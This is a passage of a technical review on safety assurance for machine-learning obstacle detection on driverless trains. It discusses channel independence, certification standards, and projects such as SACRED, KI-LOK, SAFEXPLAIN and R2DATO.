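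Two channels that detect an obstacle for different reasons can still miss it together, for example when snow covers both the wheels and the grille. The test could also reject two good channels, because both should respond to the obstacle itself. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would show more directly whether they fail separately. The paper doesn't report such a count or a run of the proposed test.

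The design also increases false alarms, which the hazard rate doesn't include. If each channel independently gave a false alarm in 2 per cent of the kilometres with a clear track, the six together would stop the train about 11 times per 100 km.

A further obstacle, as Gleirscher and colleagues point out, is that EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, while a network's mistakes are systematic. The researchers therefore rely on UL 4600 to allow the argument. UL 4600 may settle the formal question, but the six channels would still actually need to be independent. The paper shows what a convincing calculation would look like and which numbers it needs, but that is not enough to support its claim that the function is "already certifiable today".

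### Dividing the argument among levels

Railenium, a French railway research institute, has a method for organising the evidence, which Tonk and colleagues published in 2023. According to Thomas and Conrad, the method has three levels, each with its own safety activities: the whole train, the systems that use machine learning, and the learned software component.

The levels help developers find different ways to handle a hazard, such as a person hidden behind a mast. At the component level, they can add images of half-hidden people. At the perception-system level, they can add a sensor with a different viewpoint. If neither is enough, the train can run more slowly on that stretch. Safe.trAIn's two tiers separate the component from the system in a similar way, but its tests went no further than the perception software. Developers are less likely to overlook the brakes if their method starts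 with the whole train.

Thomas and Conrad suggest making the lowest level more exact by dividing the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", an idea proposed by Schleiss and colleagues. Each micro-ODD is a narrow set of conditions, such as a standing person at 200 to 300 m in dry weather at dusk, with its own requirement, training data and tests. This would give assessors something closer to the detailed requirements they know from ordinary software. It would also require much more testing, because each micro-ODD with its own 1 per cent limit would need its own 299 encounters without a miss.

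Even then, Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach only basic integrity or perhaps a low SIL. The architecture has to provide the remaining integrity, which again raises the question of independent channels.

Railenium's later work on the whole train starts with an easier case, GoA2, where a driver is still in the cab. In *Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems*, Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025) model who or what controls such a train. They use STPA, a hazard analysis that attributes accidents to failures of control as well as broken parts.

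Some of the researchers behind the Railenium method have also worked on the decision to brake. *A POMDP-based approach for obstacle avoidance in autonomous trains* (Chelouati, Boussif and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when sensors leave the true situation uncertain. The model tracks the probability that an obstacle is present and weighs the expected consequences of braking against those of carrying on. It can make good use of an uncertain detector, but it needs the detector's error rates as an input, and none of this work replaces the missing evidence about perception.

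### Starting before there is a design

SACRED, a method from the University of York with support from Siemens Mobility, begins earlier than the others. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, apply it to a hypothetical driverless S-Bahn in Berlin, for which no detector exists that anyone could test. Its seven steps are:

1. Turn the idea into a description of the area and its hazards.
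2. Identify the hazards and sort them into physical and digital ones.
3. Check them with drivers and accident reports.
4. Rank them by importance.
5. Plan how the system should react to failures.
6. Compare what the system would need with available technology.
7. State the conditions in which it could operate safely.

A shopping trolley on the track could be both a physical hazard, because it could damage the train, and a digital one, because its thin bars may hardly appear in a camera image.

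The description in step 1 is an Operational Domain Model (ODM), which lists what any system has to expect in a place. Developers can exclude snow from an ODD, but an ODM for Berlin has to include it because it snows there, even if the detector can't cope with it. The ODM therefore makes it clearer what an operator gives up by narrowing the ODD.

Hunter and colleagues introduce SACRED and leave its details to later papers. For one of these, *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), they interviewed eight people, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff. The interviewees were cautious about removing drivers but welcomed technology that would help drivers read signs and signals. One safety officer pointed out that closing a railway puts people into cars, where they are at greater risk. By the same reasoning, false alarms that make trains unreliable could lead to more road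 deaths, and a limit on missed obstacles alone doesn't account for this.

*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) contains the method's first experiment. The York team recorded 25 runs on one route in a train simulator and used them to predict the driver's next power or brake setting. At cruising speed, a simple statistical model was right 65 to 75 per cent of the time. A version that accounted for the driving situation and the previous setting reached about 90 per cent. This supports the idea that route knowledge helps a machine drive, but the experiment did not test whether the machine can detect an obstacle.

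The same paper reports a small check with real images that bears more directly on detection. A detector trained on OSDaR23, which safe.trAIn also used, found no green signals at 400 m. Signals are smaller than people and OSDaR23 focuses on other objects, so the result is only weak evidence about safe.trAIn's detectors. But it shows that training on the available railway data doesn't guarantee long-range detection.

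### Checking the network while the train runs

KI-LOK, a German project that ran from April 2021 to September 2024, tried to prove as much as possible mathematically. *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* (Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach, 2024), Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's final report on the project, concludes that nobody can define correct obstacle detection mathematically. The Düsseldorf team therefore modelled the rest of the system, including the braking decision, and treated the detection network as a black box.

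With this model, they proved that a shunting train avoids dangerous situations if it moves only after correctly recognising all signals, points and obstacles and the course of the track. The proof covers simplified versions of the model, for example with signal positions known in advance, because the full model has too many states to check. The proof is useful evidence for the conventional software, but it assumes that perception is correct.

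For the network itself, Roßbach and colleagues developed an evaluation with four parts:

- **Ontology.** A formal description of the ODD also records how likely the various conditions are.
- **Test generation.** A 3D simulator produces scenes from this description.
- **Evaluation.** Testers examine the network alone and as part of the whole system, and search for weak spots.
- **Monitoring.** Software checks the network's answers while the train is running.

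If the result isn't good enough, the developers restrict the ODD or train the network with more data. Testers can use the probabilities in the ontology to weight their scenarios, which is an advantage over a plain list of conditions. Leuschel and colleagues say the method can yield the error rate to expect in service, provided the test data are representative. In Röhrig's judgement, safe.trAIn's tests failed to meet this condition.

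The team demonstrated monitoring on shunting signs, using a neural network to find a sign in the image and a conventional program to check the angle of the shapes on it. In tests with sufficient image quality, the program distinguished three kinds of sign every time. When it checked the network's answers, it removed most false detections and lost few correct ones, although it sometimes confirmed a wrong answer. In simulation, the train could hardly move without this check, because the network kept reporting stop signals that weren't there.

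Obstacle detection needs the opposite kind of check, because a program that examines what the network reports can't find a person the network hasn't reported. Leuschel and colleagues solved this for signals with a map. If the network finds no signal where the map shows one, the train stops. This method doesn't work for obstacles such as fallen trees, because no map shows where they will be. The team sees little prospect of extending the sign checker to other classes of object.

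SAFEXPLAIN, a European project scheduled to run from October 2022 to September 2025, also aimed to diagnose learned components during operation. According to *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains*, methods for explaining a network's outputs could help redundant systems detect their own faults. The Spanish research centre IKERLAN was responsible for the railway case and simulated the inputs and outputs of its algorithms to avoid buying expensive equipment. Such simulation can show that the software reacts properly to a reported fault, but not how often a camera misses a person.

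It is also unclear how close the railway case stayed to obstacle detection. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes the case as helping to find anomalies in signalling or on-board diagnostics, and the demonstration it reports was of spacecraft docking. No final results for the railway case appear to be public.

### What a lower speed removes

Several recent projects have made the detector's task easier instead of strengthening the safety argument. AutomatedTrain, which its partners presented in Berlin in September 2026, ran driverless trips without passengers at up to 40 km/h. The table compares this speed with 100 km/h, using the same braking assumptions and camera as the earlier examples.

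| | 100 km/h | 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | about 460 m | about 80 m |
| Width of a person in the image at that distance | 8 pixels | 48 pixels |
| Sideways error if the system misjudges the track by half a degree | 4.0 m | 0.7 m |
| Collision energy | 100% | 16% |

A train at 40 km/h doesn't need the long detection range that safe.trAIn's prototype didn't reach. Without passengers, it also needs less protection against heavy obstacles. But it can still easily kill someone on the track, and a network that doesn't recognise a crouching worker at 460 m may not recognise one at 80 m either.

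Where trains are parked, staff may also cross the tracks much more often than on the open line. If a person is in a train's way once in 100 operating hours, a miss rate of 1 per cent means one missed person in 10,000 hours. At this frequency, SIL 2 is measured in failures per hour instead of PFD, and it allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. The detector could therefore miss at most 0.01 per cent of people, one hundredth of safe.trAIn's target. An operator can avoid this stricter limit by keeping people off the tracks during driverless movements, but the safety argument then also depends on the fence and the work rules.

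Tiusanen and Öörni, of the Finnish research centre VTT, studied autonomous trains on industrial sites, where such control is easier. These sites typically have small networks with slow trains, and outsiders need permission to enter.

### What a person in the loop removes

RemODtrAIn uses obstacle detection to support a remote operator who moves trains in depots. If the operator is watching properly, the detector missing an obstacle isn't dangerous by itself. The developer could then argue that the operator alone is safe enough and that the detector only helps, which would remove the need for most of the proof that safe.trAIn required.

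This argument holds only if the operator keeps watching. Suppose the operator and the detector each miss 5 per cent of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25 per cent of them. If the operator comes to rely on the detector and overlooks half of the obstacles it doesn't mark, the figure rises to 2.5 per cent. The developer therefore has to test the operator and the detector together. Remote control also adds hazards that a driver in the cab doesn't face, such as a lost connection or a delayed picture.

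The project that recorded detector data in the background on Berlin S-Bahn trains needed even less of a safety argument. Because the detector couldn't influence the train, the project only had to show that the added equipment didn't disturb the train, and didn't have to prove the detector's miss rate.

No safety case for the detectors in these three projects appears to be public. Permission for a trial would also prove little about regular service, because organisers can close the track or post staff along it for a few trips.

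### European trials and the state of approval

R2DATO, which adopted safe.trAIn's division of functions, has tried obstacle detection while parking trains. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a full day of GoA4 operation on a test route. The system recognised buffer stops and other trains, and the train consistently kept at least the planned safety distance of 15 m. R2DATO thus succeeded in practice with a complete train, which safe.trAIn didn't attempt. However, buffer stops and parked trains are large, and engineers know where to expect them.

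In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, the project's safety analysis for automated driving, Foreste and Viacava (2025) examined the modules that drive the train and process its data, but left perception to another work package. For each hazard, they looked for existing safeguards that would limit the harm if a module failed. For example, automatic train protection brakes the train if the driving module accelerates too much. They assumed that these safeguards are fully independent of the new modules.

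A person on an open line has hardly any comparable safeguard if the system fails to detect them, because the driver used to provide it. Even with such safeguards, Foreste and Viacava could not confirm the designers' assumption that the driving module needs only basic integrity. They also report that an earlier project had already found some of the same safety problems. That project's safety experts gave their results to the designers with little discussion, and some of the gaps are still in the specification. One of the next steps is to combine Foreste and Viacava's analysis with the one for perception.

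R2DATO is also moving towards the kind of line that safe.trAIn targeted. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) sets out demonstrations in a regional railway environment with components from AZD, Alstom, Faiveley and Indra. These are meant to provide technical and operational feedback on the designs and are not an application for approval. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have approved an on-board obstacle detector to replace the driver of a passenger train on an open main line.
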